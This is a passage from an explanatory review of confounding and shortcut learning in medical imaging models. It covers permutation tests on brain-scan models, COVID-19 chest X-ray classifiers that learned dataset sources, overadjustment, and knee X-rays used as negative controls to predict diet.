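Spisak applied the partial test to models trained on functional MRI from 1,865 people. The features measured how closely activity in different brain regions rose and fell together. One model predicted fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, in 999 healthy participants of the Human Connectome Project. The other predicted autism in 402 people with autism and 464 without, from the ABIDE collection, which combines scans from many centres.

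He tested two suspected confounders for each model, first on raw features and then after two standard corrections, feature regression and ComBat. Feature regression subtracts from each feature whatever the confounder predicts linearly. ComBat adjusts for differences between batches of data, such as scans from different centres.

| Model | Confounder | R² between raw scores and confounder | p, raw | p, after regression | p, after ComBat |
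|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Acquisition batch | 0.071 | <0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| Intelligence | Age group | 0.034 | <0.0001 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Autism | Imaging centre | 0.169 | <0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.009 |
| Autism | Head motion | 0.111 | <0.0001 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The test flagged all four confounders in the raw models. One of them, acquisition batch (the phase of the project in which someone was scanned), had received little attention before. Spisak suggests that the kind of people who volunteered may have changed as the project became better known.

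The autism model's scores were more strongly associated with the imaging centre (R² = 0.169) than with the diagnosis (0.126). For some centres, the predicted probabilities were so far off that the model might have classified every participant as healthy. ComBat, which was designed to remove differences between centres, reduced the association with centre to 0.05 but left a significant bias.

Correcting for the centre raised the autism model's AUC from 0.71 to 0.75 with both regression and ComBat, so the centre had not inflated the model's performance. Autism was only weakly associated with the centre (R² = 0.019), and differences between centres mostly added noise. Correcting for head motion lowered the AUC slightly, to 0.69 with regression and 0.70 with ComBat. Part of the original performance may therefore have come from motion, or the corrections may have removed some real signal along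 with the effects of motion.

The p-values of 1.0 after regression are a little odd, though they look reassuring. They mean that the scores were less associated with the confounder than practically all the shuffled copies were. Regression had evened out the differences between centres more than chance would, and the test cannot detect overcorrection.

Spisak reported the full test only in an earlier preprint, *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling* (2021). It was significant for all the raw models (p < 0.0001), so none of them relied solely on any one of these confounders. The preprint also reported that regression failed badly on head motion and reversed the direction of the bias, a result absent from the published version. The success of regression in the table may therefore depend on implementation details.

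### Sleep and the brain in 28,088 people

A much larger study shows how little a significant full test can mean. In *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?*, Raimondo, Bi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict seven sleep traits, such as insomnia, snoring and being a morning or evening person, from 4,677 brain measurements. The data came from 28,088 participants in UK Biobank, a health study of British volunteers. The models did poorly, with balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) ranging from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.59.

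The team tested the best models with age and sex as the suspected confounders. The partial test was significant for every trait except being a morning or evening person. The full test was significant for all seven (p ≤ 0.001), so age and sex did not fully explain the predictions.

When the researchers trained the same algorithms on age and sex alone, the resulting models performed about as well as the brain models for most traits. The brain models did better for sleep duration, and worse for daytime naps and ease of getting up. With so many participants, even a tiny amount of extra information from the scans makes the full test significant. A p-value does not measure how much of the performance comes from the confounder, and a baseline model without the images gives a better idea.

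The exception for morning and evening types is also weak evidence that the model is unconfounded, because the two groups differed slightly in age and bias is hard to detect in a model that predicts almost nothing.

### A false alarm caused by severity

The partial test treats everyone with the same label as interchangeable. But diseases vary in severity, and severity often affects how the patient is imaged.

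Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with pneumonia, 500 severe and 500 mild. Staff use the portable machine for 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Another 1,000 patients are healthy, and half of them have portable images. A model detects the state of the lungs perfectly and uses nothing else in the image. It gives every severe case a score of 0.9, every mild case 0.6 and every healthy patient 0.1, regardless of the machine used.

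Among patients with pneumonia, the average scores are

portable: (400 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.6) / 500 = 0.84

fixed: (100 × 0.9 + 400 × 0.6) / 500 = 0.66.

The scores differ by 0.18 between machines, although the machine has no effect on them. Over all 2,000 patients, R² between score and machine is about 0.017, compared with an average of about 0.0005 in the shuffled copies. The partial test would almost certainly reject its null hypothesis. The rejection is correct, because the scores depend statistically on the machine given a yes/no label, but it becomes a false alarm if someone takes it to mean that the model has detected the machine.

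A second model cannot distinguish severe from mild pneumonia but does recognise the machine. It gives patients with pneumonia 0.84 on portable images and 0.66 on fixed ones, and healthy patients 0.1. With yes/no labels, the average difference in score between machines is the same for both models. With three labels (healthy, mild and severe), the difference disappears for the first model, because it scores all severe cases 0.9 and all mild ones 0.6. For the second model, the difference remains 0.18 among both mild and severe cases. With finer labels, the test would therefore flag only the second model.

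The finer labels have to be accurate. If the recorded grade is wrong for one patient in five, regardless of the machine, the first model's difference within each grade shrinks only from 0.18 to 0.13, and the test would still reject in a sample of this size. The labels also should not come from the same images, because blur can affect the grade as well as the score.

Measuring the confounder coarsely has the opposite effect and can hide a real bias. In the Parkinson's data, splitting age into two groups at 58 revealed much less confounding than splitting it into four. People within a broad age group still differ in age, so shuffling labels among them destroys part of the association the test is supposed to preserve.

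Severity might also explain some of the brain scan findings. If people with more pronounced autism move more in the scanner, a sound model could give higher scores to people who move more, even among those with the diagnosis. The bias by centre is harder to explain this way, because a difference in severity would not make a sound model classify nearly everyone at one centre as healthy.

*DISCO* (2025) describes a method for training models to satisfy the condition behind the partial test, which is that predictions are independent of the other attributes given the label. It proves that, under an assumed causal diagram, a model that meets this condition is free of the spurious and indirect effects the method targets. However, the pneumonia example shows that a model can violate the condition without using any shortcut.

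### The harm of adjusting for everything

A developer who acts on the false alarm may make a good model worse. Suppose the developer retrains the first pneumonia model until patients with pneumonia have the same average score on both machines. The retrained model could do this by scoring portable images 0.09 lower and fixed images 0.09 higher. Both averages are then 0.75, and the partial test no longer flags the model. But a severe case now scores 0.81 on the portable machine and 0.99 on the fixed one, so equally ill patients get different scores because of the machine, which did not happen before the retraining.

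Epidemiologists call this overadjustment, which means adjusting for a variable when doing so increases bias. It often happens when researchers adjust for a mediator, a step on the path from cause to effect. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows that adjusting for a mediator can exaggerate or reverse an estimated effect, although many researchers assume that it can only weaken one. In the paper's simulated example, breast cancer risk is 2 percentage points higher in women with more education than in other women, and adjusting for smoking raises the difference to 13 points. Education reduces smoking in the simulation, and smoking raises the risk, so the adjustment removes a protective path and leaves the harmful ones.

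Komeyer, Eickhoff and colleagues, in *Confounder control in biomedicine necessitates conceptual considerations beyond statistical evaluations*, predicted hand grip strength from grey matter volume in UK Biobank. The correlation between predicted and true strength was 0.64. Switching to another type of brain feature or another algorithm reduced it to 0.58, while regressing out age and sex reduced it to 0.08. Whether this correction is useful depends on the question. The drop to 0.08 shows that the model had learned very little about grip strength beyond age and sex, at least in linear terms. But sex affects muscle mass through testosterone, so regressing out sex also removes part of the biology of strength.

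Komeyer and colleagues add that in a dataset this large, nearly every variable correlates with nearly every other. The length of the working week correlated more strongly with grip strength (0.25) than age did (0.16 in absolute value), yet correcting brain scans for working hours makes little biological sense. Correlation alone is therefore a poor way to choose what to adjust for.

Sinha and Raamana (2025), in *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, used simulated data to test the common belief that extra adjustments do no harm. Adjusting for the wrong variables could increase the bias, and so could adjusting for a true confounder, because its bias may have been offsetting the bias from another variable. They recommend measuring the bias that remains after each set of adjustments, but their measure relies on restricted permutations, which have the problems described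 above. A change in an estimate after adjustment also does not show whether the variable is a confounder, a mediator or something else, as *Regression adjustment for causal inference* points out.

Correction can also add information about the confounder to the features. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* (Kuhles, Hamdan and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem, which Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) named *confound-leakage*. It can occur when researchers regress out a confounder linearly and then train a nonlinear model. For example, if a feature is always 0 or 1, and regression subtracts 0.03 from every man's value and nothing from any woman's, men have −0.03 or 0.97 and women have 0 or 1. A decision tree can then identify a person's sex from the decimals, even if the original feature barely differed between the sexes. Rerunning the partial test after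 a correction is a good way to catch this.

### Only variables with a name and a record

The tests don't examine the model's features, so they work just as well on a deep network whose features nobody can describe. But they require a recorded value of the confounder for every patient. Spisak could detect the effect of acquisition batch because the project had recorded the batch.

A model that passes the partial test for scanner, age and sex may still rely on something that no hospital records. Detecting unmeasured confounding takes a different method, such as the negative control outcomes discussed later. The partial test also cannot detect a recorded confounder that coincides exactly with the label. If all the diseased images come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another, every shuffled copy of the hospital variable that preserves its relationship to the label is identical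 to the original, so the test can never reject the null hypothesis.

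## COVID-19 X-ray models: selection bias and complete confounding

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams trained models on this kind of data, with all the infected patients from one source and all the uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical model to find out what it had learned. Their study, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2021. They call the problem "worst-case confounding", and Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that it allows an AI system "to just learn to recognize datasets".

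### Training on one dataset and testing on another

The first dataset imitated the datasets used for the published models. Its 408 positive X-rays, from 262 patients, came from GitHub-COVID, a collection of images from websites and figures in scientific papers. Its 112,120 negative X-rays were the NIH collection that Zech and colleagues had also used. DeGrave and colleagues intended the second dataset to be less confounded. Its 1,596 positive images came from BIMCV-COVID-19+ and its 96,270 negative images from PadChest. Both collections came from the Valencia region of Spain, and a shared research team had published them. But PadChest covers a single hospital and BIMCV-COVID-19+ covers several, and the two date from different periods.

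The team trained a standard network on each dataset and tested it on both. Models trained on the first dataset performed well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. If performance means AUC above chance, a drop from 1 to 0.75 would be a loss of half. Models trained on the Spanish data also performed well on new Spanish images and poorly on the other dataset, although the researchers had expected data from a single region to contain fewer shortcuts.

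Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran a similar experiment with more precautions. They avoided images copied from publications, cropped every X-ray to the lungs, and used patients with other kinds of pneumonia as controls. The AUCs were:

| COVID-19 images for training | Pneumonia images for training | New images, same sources | Unseen sources |
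|---|---|---|---|
| Hannover, Germany | NIH, United States | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Valencia, Spain | Valencia, Spain | 0.96 | 0.63 |

The perfect score is suspicious because COVID-19 and other pneumonias can look alike, and Ben Ahmed and colleagues doubt that any algorithm could tell them apart perfectly using the lungs. The score of 0.38 is worse than chance, so this model probably relied on some property of the images that was associated with the opposite class in the new sources. Using one region for both classes narrowed the gap, but it remained large.

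### How sampling created the association

In the COVID-19 datasets, source and disease are associated because researchers took infected patients from one place and uninfected patients from another. The source of an X-ray has no effect on whether the patient caught the virus, whereas in the pneumonia study the hospital influenced both the label and the image, which made it a confounder. In a causal diagram of the COVID-19 data, disease and source both have arrows into selection into the dataset, and the model receives data only from selected patients. Castro and colleagues give curated benchmark datasets as an example of this pattern. Epidemiologists would call this selection bias, though most machine learning papers call it confounding.

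The date of the X-ray, however, is a true confounder because it affects both disease and image. Nobody had COVID-19 before late 2019, and imaging equipment changes over the years. This confounding is additional to the selection bias, because researchers could have taken both groups from the same months.

Epidemiologists can calculate how much selection distorts an association. Suppose patients come from hospitals A and B, and let s_1A be the probability that a diseased patient at A enters the dataset, s_0A the probability for a healthy patient at A, and so on. The odds ratio compares the odds of disease at A with the odds at B, and

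observed odds ratio = true odds ratio × (s_1A × s_0B) / (s_0A × s_1B).

In a hypothetical example, hospitals A and B each have 100 diseased and 900 healthy patients, so the true odds ratio between hospital and disease is 1. A research team samples 80% of the diseased and 20% of the healthy patients at A, and the reverse at B. The dataset then has 80 diseased and 180 healthy patients from A, and 20 diseased and 720 healthy ones from B. The observed odds ratio is 16, so a model can predict disease better by recognising the hospital.

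Epidemiologists detect such a bias by comparing the people in a study with the population they came from. In this example, 31% of the sampled patients at A are diseased, compared with 10% of all patients there. Comparing ages in the same way would have exposed a problem in some COVID-19 studies that Ben Ahmed and colleagues list. Those studies took their control images from children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were over 40 on average, so a model could separate the groups by rib cage size.

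To correct the bias, epidemiologists weight each person by 1 divided by their probability of selection. Each of the 80 diseased patients from A counts as 1.25 patients and each of the 20 from B counts as 5, which restores 100 at each hospital. Weighting the healthy patients the same way restores 900 at each, and the odds ratio returns to 1.

This requires knowing the selection probabilities, and Castro and colleagues warn that recovery is difficult without assumptions about exactly how selection worked. For GitHub-COVID, even the source population is hard to identify. A doctor chose an X-ray to illustrate a paper, perhaps because it showed the disease unusually clearly, and someone later copied it into the collection, but nobody recorded the patients whose X-rays were not used.

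Most public COVID-19 collections had similar gaps. Garcia Santa Cruz, Bossa and colleagues (2021), in *Public Covid-19 X-ray datasets and their impact on model bias*, identified more than a hundred datasets and found only nine with enough documentation to assess the risk of bias. They excluded collections of case reports, datasets with no information about the patients, and "remixes" of other datasets. Most of the datasets used in 201 published papers were not among the nine.

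### Two empty cells

Even perfect records of how patients entered the first dataset would not have rescued it, as a table of source against disease makes clear:

| Source | COVID-19 | No COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub-COVID | 408 | 0 |
| NIH | 0 | 112,120 |

Two of the four cells are empty, which violates positivity. Each of the standard tools needs something from those cells:

- Stratification by source would compare infected and uninfected patients within GitHub-COVID, and then within the NIH collection. Neither contains both.
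- Matching would look for an uninfected control from the same source as each infected patient. There isn't one. Matching on age and sex would still be possible, but each pair would consist of one GitHub-COVID image and one NIH image.
- Weighting can make 20 patients stand for 100, but it cannot make zero patients stand for anyone. The selection probability is 0, and the weight would be 1/0.

The earlier formula for an artefact's AUC, 0.5 + (p − q)/2, gives the same answer. All the diseased patients and none of the healthy ones come from GitHub-COVID, so p is 1, q is 0, and recognising the source gives an AUC of 1. A within-source AUC can't be calculated because no source contains both diseased and healthy patients. In the pneumonia study, about a quarter of the pairs behind the pooled AUC compared patients from the same hospital.

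Training methods that try to remove the source from a model's features fail for the same reason. In these data, "positive" and "from GitHub-COVID" are the same label, so a model that cannot distinguish the sources cannot distinguish the classes. DeGrave and colleagues point out that this rules out unsupervised domain adaptation, a popular family of these methods.

The two cells are empty for different reasons. The NIH released its images before the pandemic, so sampling more of them could not have added a patient with COVID-19. But the hospitals behind the published figures surely had uninfected patients, whose X-rays researchers could in principle have collected.

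In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek's main recommendation is that every institution in a study should contribute both positive and negative images. The proportions need not be equal. *EnD* (2021) uses a collection from two Italian hospitals, one with 297 positive and 150 negative images and the other with 129 positive and 322 negative. Source and disease are still associated, with an odds ratio of about 4.9, and ranking images by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.69. An ordinary model trained on these images was biased towards the source. But each hospital supplied many positive and negative images, so the researchers could detect the bias by testing on each hospital separately.

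### Other explanations for the drop

A fall in performance on external data does not by itself prove that a model used a shortcut, and DeGrave and colleagues tested three other explanations. One was the size of the network, since large networks may be especially prone to learning spurious associations. But the gap between internal and external performance was no smaller with an older, simpler network or with a logistic regression on 1,024 fixed features. Another was the labelling scheme, since their main model predicted 14 other conditions alongside COVID-19. A simpler scheme did not reduce the gap either.

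The third explanation is that "COVID-19" meant different things in the two datasets. An X-ray in a scientific paper probably shows visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient can have normal-looking lungs. The team therefore relabelled the Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap persisted. The relabelling accounts for infections that are invisible on an X-ray, but not fully for severity, because visible disease in the Spanish patients could still have been milder than in the journal cases.

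A later comparison makes severity an unlikely explanation. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, trained one model on COVIDx, a public collection merged from several sources, and another on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, a US hospital system. The Henry Ford patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals and the same months, and the team labelled them by test results from within a week of the X-ray. The two training sets were similar in size. The AUCs were:

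| Training data | Internal test | University of Wisconsin | Valencia | MIDRC (many US institutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The Henry Ford model did much better than the other model on the same external patients, despite its far lower internal AUC, so those patients cannot have been too mildly ill for a model to recognise. An AUC of just under 0.8 may be close to the best achievable with an X-ray. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports AUCs between 0.79 and 0.82 on the same four test populations. At its fixed threshold, the model detected only about half of the infected patients.

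### Moving the markers and the shoulders

To find out which cues their own models used, DeGrave and colleagues started with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to the score. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often side markers, arrows, the corners of the image or the diaphragm. Saliency maps can only suggest which cues a model uses, so the team then edited the images.

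Markers looked different in the two sources. The researchers took one positive and one negative X-ray, swapped their markers, and measured the change in the model's log odds of COVID-19. The log odds fell by 5.63 for the positive image, dividing the odds by about 280, and rose by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million. A rise that large would take a predicted probability of one in a million to about 50%.

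Pasting anything into an X-ray disturbs it and might change the score, whatever the pasted patch contains. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. If r of the n random patches change the score more than the marker does, the p-value is

p = (r + 1) / (n + 1).

For the positive image, p was 0.001, so none of the 1,000 patches lowered the score as much as the marker did. For the negative image, p was 0.005, so four patches raised the score more than the marker did. The p-values show that the marker mattered more than almost anything else in these two images. They don't show how often markers decide the result across the dataset, because the sample consists of patches rather than patients.

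The shoulder test worked in the same way. Shoulders were usually at the upper edge of the positive images and slightly lower in the negative ones. When the researchers moved the shoulders and collarbones in an uninfected patient's X-ray to the top corners, leaving the lungs unchanged, the log odds rose by 6.57 (p = 0.005), which multiplies the odds by about 700.

Image edits work where stratification fails because they don't need a real patient in the empty cell. Adding a GitHub-COVID marker to an NIH image fills that cell for that one feature. But someone has to suspect the feature first, and it has to be something that can be cut out and moved.

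Generated images can reveal shortcuts without researchers having to list possible ones in advance. DeGrave and colleagues trained a pair of networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa, requiring that an image converted and then converted back match the original. The networks changed whatever distinguished the two groups. They altered the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but they also frequently added or removed markers and altered the edges of the image. The team's classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class.

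This confirms that the alterations included most of what the classifiers used. Because the lungs and markers changed together, it does not separate their effects, and the evidence for particular shortcuts comes mainly from the manual edits. The lung changes show that the data contained real signs of disease that a network could learn.

### Shortcuts that work at the next hospital

External validation revealed that these models relied on shortcuts, but DeGrave and colleagues argue that it can miss shortcuts that work in both datasets. They trained separate networks to recognise a patient's sex and the X-ray view, and both networks also performed well on the other dataset. A model can therefore use either cue and still pass external validation if the cue is linked to infection in the same way in both datasets.

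How much this matters depends on the cue. If 60% of infected patients and 50% of uninfected ones are men, sex alone gives an AUC of only 0.55. View can have a much larger effect, as in the portable machine example. The experiment shows that networks can recognise sex and view in new hospitals, but not that the COVID-19 models used these cues.

There is better evidence for patient positioning. The shoulder test suggests that the models used it, and the team found that positioning differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets. This could happen because the external test had the same flaw as the training data. Its Spanish positives and negatives also came from separate collections, so the external AUC only compared positives and negatives from different sources. Some of the performance that survived the transfer may therefore have come from positioning.

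DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Half of the performance disappeared in the external test, and they attribute part of the rest to shortcuts that work in both datasets. It is plausible that shortcuts inflated performance, but nobody measured how much of the remaining half they explain, and the argument assumes that they explain all of the half that disappeared.

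Ben Ahmed and colleagues also suspected that some shortcuts work across datasets. Their model trained on Spanish COVID-19 images correctly classified 88% of images from Arkansas, while the one trained on German images correctly classified 68%. However, all the Arkansas images were positive, so a model that classified every image as positive would have scored 100%. The Spanish model may have scored higher only because it tended to classify more images as positive.

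Ben Ahmed and colleagues then tried to adapt the German-trained model to new sources, using 80 more COVID-19 images from Valencia and 80 more pneumonia images from Stanford. Accuracy on those sources improved, but each new source again supplied only one class, so the model could have improved by learning to recognise which source an image came from. They acknowledge that they had not shown that the model relied on medically relevant features.

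A better external test would take infected and uninfected patients from the same hospitals and then stratify them by sex and X-ray view. Hospitals usually record these two variables, and each stratum normally includes patients from both classes, so the usual epidemiological tools work again.

### Contrast, sharpness and recent audits

Cropping an X-ray to the lungs removes markers and shoulders but leaves contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine, its settings and the manufacturer's software. Zhang and colleagues call these "intrinsic" shortcuts because signs of disease also consist of contrast and fine detail, so nobody can remove the shortcuts without removing those signs too. Hospitals rarely record contrast and sharpness as variables, so the team built neural networks to measure them.

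The researchers randomly split 46,894 normal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR into two halves and altered the contrast of one half. Neither half contained disease, so a network trained to separate them could learn only contrast. They trained another network for sharpness in the same way. They then tested each of these "shortcut detectives" on the Henry Ford images. To pass, a network had to fail to separate infected from uninfected patients on the original images, with an AUC near 0.5, and separate them perfectly once the researchers had added the shortcut to one group's images.

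On COVIDx, the sharpness detector separated COVID-19 images from the others with an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detector with 0.81, although neither was trained on COVID-19 images. On the collections from Wisconsin, Valencia and MIDRC, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. Investigators can run this test on a dataset before they train a diagnostic model. The test assumes that the Henry Ford images are free of the shortcut, and the evidence for that is indirect, since it comes from a model that was trained on them and kept its performance on images from elsewhere. The sharpness detector also had an AUC of 0.56 on the Henry Ford images, so small deviations from 0.5 are hard to interpret.

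The detector results are also a reason not to fill the empty cells with synthetic patients, because a model could learn to recognise the synthetic images. Zhang and colleagues applied the detectors to 943 normal X-rays generated by an AI model and 1,000 real ones. The contrast detector had an AUC of 0.05, so it separated the two almost perfectly, but with the order reversed.

Public collections from before the pandemic are no safer to combine in this way. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that models can identify an image's source almost perfectly, as Dack and Dai also found. Its four collections include the NIH and PadChest images that DeGrave used as negatives. Taking all the cases of a disease from one of these collections and all the controls from another would recreate the two empty cells.

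*JDCNet Uses Confidence Gated Privileged Modality Distillation* (2026) describes X-ray models trained on 510 patients from the Valencian BIMCV collections, with positives and negatives from two separate releases. On 63 positive and 63 negative X-rays from MIDRC, every model performed at chance. The AUCs were at chance too, so a different threshold would not have helped. The paper lists the separate releases as one possible cause, along with differences in acquisition and in how the two collections defined a case, but did not test which was responsible. With only 126 images, the uncertainty around an AUC of 0.5 is about ±0.10, so the models may have retained a little ability. Zhang and colleagues had found no contrast or sharpness shortcut in their selection of BIMCV images, so if a shortcut caused the failure, it may be one that their detectors were not built to find.

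## Predicting diet from knee X-rays: negative control outcomes

Spisak's permutation tests require a recorded value of the suspected confounder for every patient, and the detectors in the COVID-19 studies can find only contrast and sharpness. Both methods require investigators to specify a possible confounder in advance. With a negative control outcome, they can look for bias without first specifying its source. They repeat the analysis with an outcome that the exposure cannot affect, such as hospital admission before the flu season in the vaccine study described earlier, and any association that remains is a sign of bias.

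### The two conditions

Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularised the term "negative control" in epidemiology in 2010. According to *Negative controls and how to use them*, they took the idea from laboratory scientists, who repeat an experiment without its active ingredient. Let A be the exposure, Y the outcome and U the unmeasured confounders that connect them. A negative control outcome N has to meet two conditions:

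1. A has no effect on N, either directly or through other variables.
2. The unmeasured confounders U that connect A with Y also connect A with N.

*A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) puts these conditions into formal causal notation. Injuries could serve as a negative control outcome for a flu vaccine, because the vaccine doesn't prevent them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk ratio between vaccinated and unvaccinated people is 0.82 for flu, which looks like protection, and 0.83 for injuries. General health could explain both figures if healthier people are more likely to get vaccinated and less likely to have either flu or an accident.

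The second condition is easy to neglect. Vaccination has no effect on whether a person's surname has an even number of letters, so this outcome meets the first condition. But it fails the second because it is unrelated to health, and it would show no association with vaccination even if the study were badly confounded.

One can apply the method to an imaging model by treating the model's score as the exposure and the label as the outcome. Because a score doesn't cause anything, the first condition changes slightly to require that the control label have no causal link, in either direction, with the anatomy in the image. The second condition now requires that the control label and the diagnosis share the same associations with acquisition.

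### Beans and beer

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from a knee X-ray whether the patient avoids refried beans (AUC 0.63) and whether the patient avoids beer (AUC 0.73). The networks were ResNet18s, a small, standard design that was already fairly old, so the result did not depend on an unusually powerful model.

The team used more than 25,000 knee X-rays, as Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports, and took the diet labels from surveys the patients had filled in. The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study at several clinical centres that followed people aged 45 to 79 who had knee arthritis or a high risk of it.

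Hill and colleagues traced the predictions to confounding variables in the images. Ocean State Media's *Dartmouth Study Shows AI Could Be ‘Double-Edged Sword’ in Medical Research* lists the patient's race and sex, the city and the model of the X-ray machine. In an earlier study, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet18 to identify the clinical centre from the images, and it was right more than 95% of the time. They also found that patients' characteristics and outcomes differed considerably between centres. A network could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

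When the researchers then removed variables such as the manufacturer or the site, the networks still picked up other patterns, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't* calls these attempts "only marginally successful". Hill's explanation is that a network prevented from learning one cue will learn another it had previously ignored.

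Hill and colleagues present the work as a case study of shortcut learning. Treating diet as a negative control outcome is an interpretation, but it fits the design well, because diet should not be visible in a knee X-ray.

The result is unlikely to be due to chance. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* warns that networks can find patterns even in random numbers. But such patterns don't help on new patients, so a network trained on shuffled diet labels should score about 0.5 on a proper test set. The network trained on real labels did better because diet is associated with something in the images. A saliency map that highlights part of a knee can look like a medical finding when it isn't one, and the same paper calls the study's maps for the bean task spurious.

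### How weak cues add up

A small example shows how little it takes to reach such an AUC. Suppose two sites supply equal numbers of patients, and 60% of patients avoid beans at the first site and 40% at the second. Then 60% of all avoiders and 40% of all bean eaters come from the first site. A network that recognises the site and nothing else has, by the formula used earlier for portable machines, an AUC of

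0.5 + (0.6 − 0.4)/2 = 0.60.

The bean result is only slightly higher than this. For site alone to produce the 0.73 for beer, 73% of patients at one site and 27% at the other would have to avoid beer, which is an unlikely difference between two groups of older Americans with knee problems.

Several weak cues would do it more easily. Suppose a network picks up as many as five cues, such as site, sex and scanner, each as informative as the site in the bean example and independent of the others among people with the same diet. If the network counts how many cues point towards avoidance, its AUC is 0.60 with one cue, 0.65 with two, 0.68 with three, 0.71 with four and 0.73 with five.

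This also suggests why removing cues helped so little. Removing one of the five lowers the AUC only from 0.73 to 0.71, even if the network doesn't replace it with another cue. If the network does replace it, as in Hill's account, the drop would be even smaller. Real cues also overlap, since a centre tends to own particular scanners, so removing either the centre or the scanner cue has less effect.

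A baseline without images, like the one in the sleep study, would be a useful addition to such an experiment. If a model given only the recorded site, sex, race and scanner predicts beer drinking with an AUC of 0.73, the images need not contain any further information about diet. If the baseline reaches only 0.65, the network has probably found a cue that is missing from the records.

### When an absurd label is not absurd enough

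Beer is a worse negative control than beans because it may be causally linked to the anatomy in the image, which would violate the first condition. Heavy drinkers may weigh more, and weight changes both the soft tissue around the knee and the wear on the joint. People who take painkillers for bad knees may also give up alcohol. These links are probably weak, but an AUC of 0.73 is not large, and it doesn't show how much of the prediction came from the scanner and how much from the patient's body.

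Chest X-rays provide a clearer case. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) describes networks trained on MIMIC-CXR to predict whether patients had Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes (AUC 0.70), and whether they were married (AUC 0.65). Insurance isn't visible in a chest X-ray, but the insurance network focused on the edges of bones and on joints. This suggests that it was estimating age, and most Americans over 65 have a different public insurance. The researchers suspected that other correlations in the data explained both results.

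The signs of age in a skeleton are real anatomy, so a network can use them to predict an implausible label without relying on any acquisition artefact. Whether that success matters for a diagnostic model depends on whether age is legitimate context for the diagnosis, as discussed in the hip fracture section.

Other faults in the analysis can also let a network predict diet from knee X-rays. If X-rays of the same person are in both the training and test data, a network could recognise the knee and output the diet recorded for it in training. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, note more generally that a spurious association with a negative control may come from selection, measurement error or missing data as well as from confounding. The method is therefore more reliable for detecting a problem than for identifying its cause.

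### Testing the dataset and testing the model

In the bean experiment, the researchers trained a new network to predict an implausible label, diet. The result shows that the images contain cues associated with diet, and that this kind of network will find them if they help it predict the label. But as Hill and colleagues write, a network's ability to learn a variable "merely establishes potential", so the result does not show that an arthritis model trained on the same images uses those cues.

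The analogy with the vaccine example fails here because retraining the network changes both the outcome and the score, which is the exposure in epidemiological terms. When epidemiologists replace flu with injury as the outcome, they are still studying the same vaccine in the same people. But a network retrained to predict bean consumption uses new features to produce a new score, and the bias in that score need not resemble the bias in the original.

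Alternatively, investigators can leave the diagnostic model unchanged and check whether its existing scores predict bean avoidance among patients with the same disease status. This amounts to Spisak's partial test with diet in place of the recorded confounder. The advantage of using diet is that it may be associated with many cues at once, including ones that no hospital has recorded. However, this approach has the same weakness as Spisak's, since diet and severity may be related among patients with the same diagnosis.

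Researchers have retrained models to predict implausible labels from images of knees and chests, but no imaging study appears to have checked a finished diagnostic model's scores against such a label in patients with equal disease. *Specificity of Artificial Intelligence-enhanced Electrocardiography for Cardiovascular Diagnosis and Risk Prediction* comes closest, but it used electrical recordings of the heart instead of images. The study ran five finished models for specific heart conditions on one recording each from 233,689 people and compared the scores with a wide range of diagnoses. Each model's score was associated with the condition it was built to detect, but also about as strongly, or more strongly, with many other heart and circulatory conditions.

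That design keeps the model fixed, as the second test requires, but the other labels are not negative controls because heart conditions cause each other and share causes. A score for one condition should therefore predict the others to some extent. The study also used a model that predicts sex as a negative control for the analysis. The sex model's scores did not cluster on heart and circulatory conditions in the same way, so not every model of heart recordings produces this pattern.

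Among imaging studies, *RoentMod* describes a check somewhat like the second test. The software edits a chest X-ray to add the signs of one disease. Existing diagnostic models given the edited X-rays raised their scores for other diseases too. As with the heart recordings, the models stayed fixed and the labels were medically plausible.

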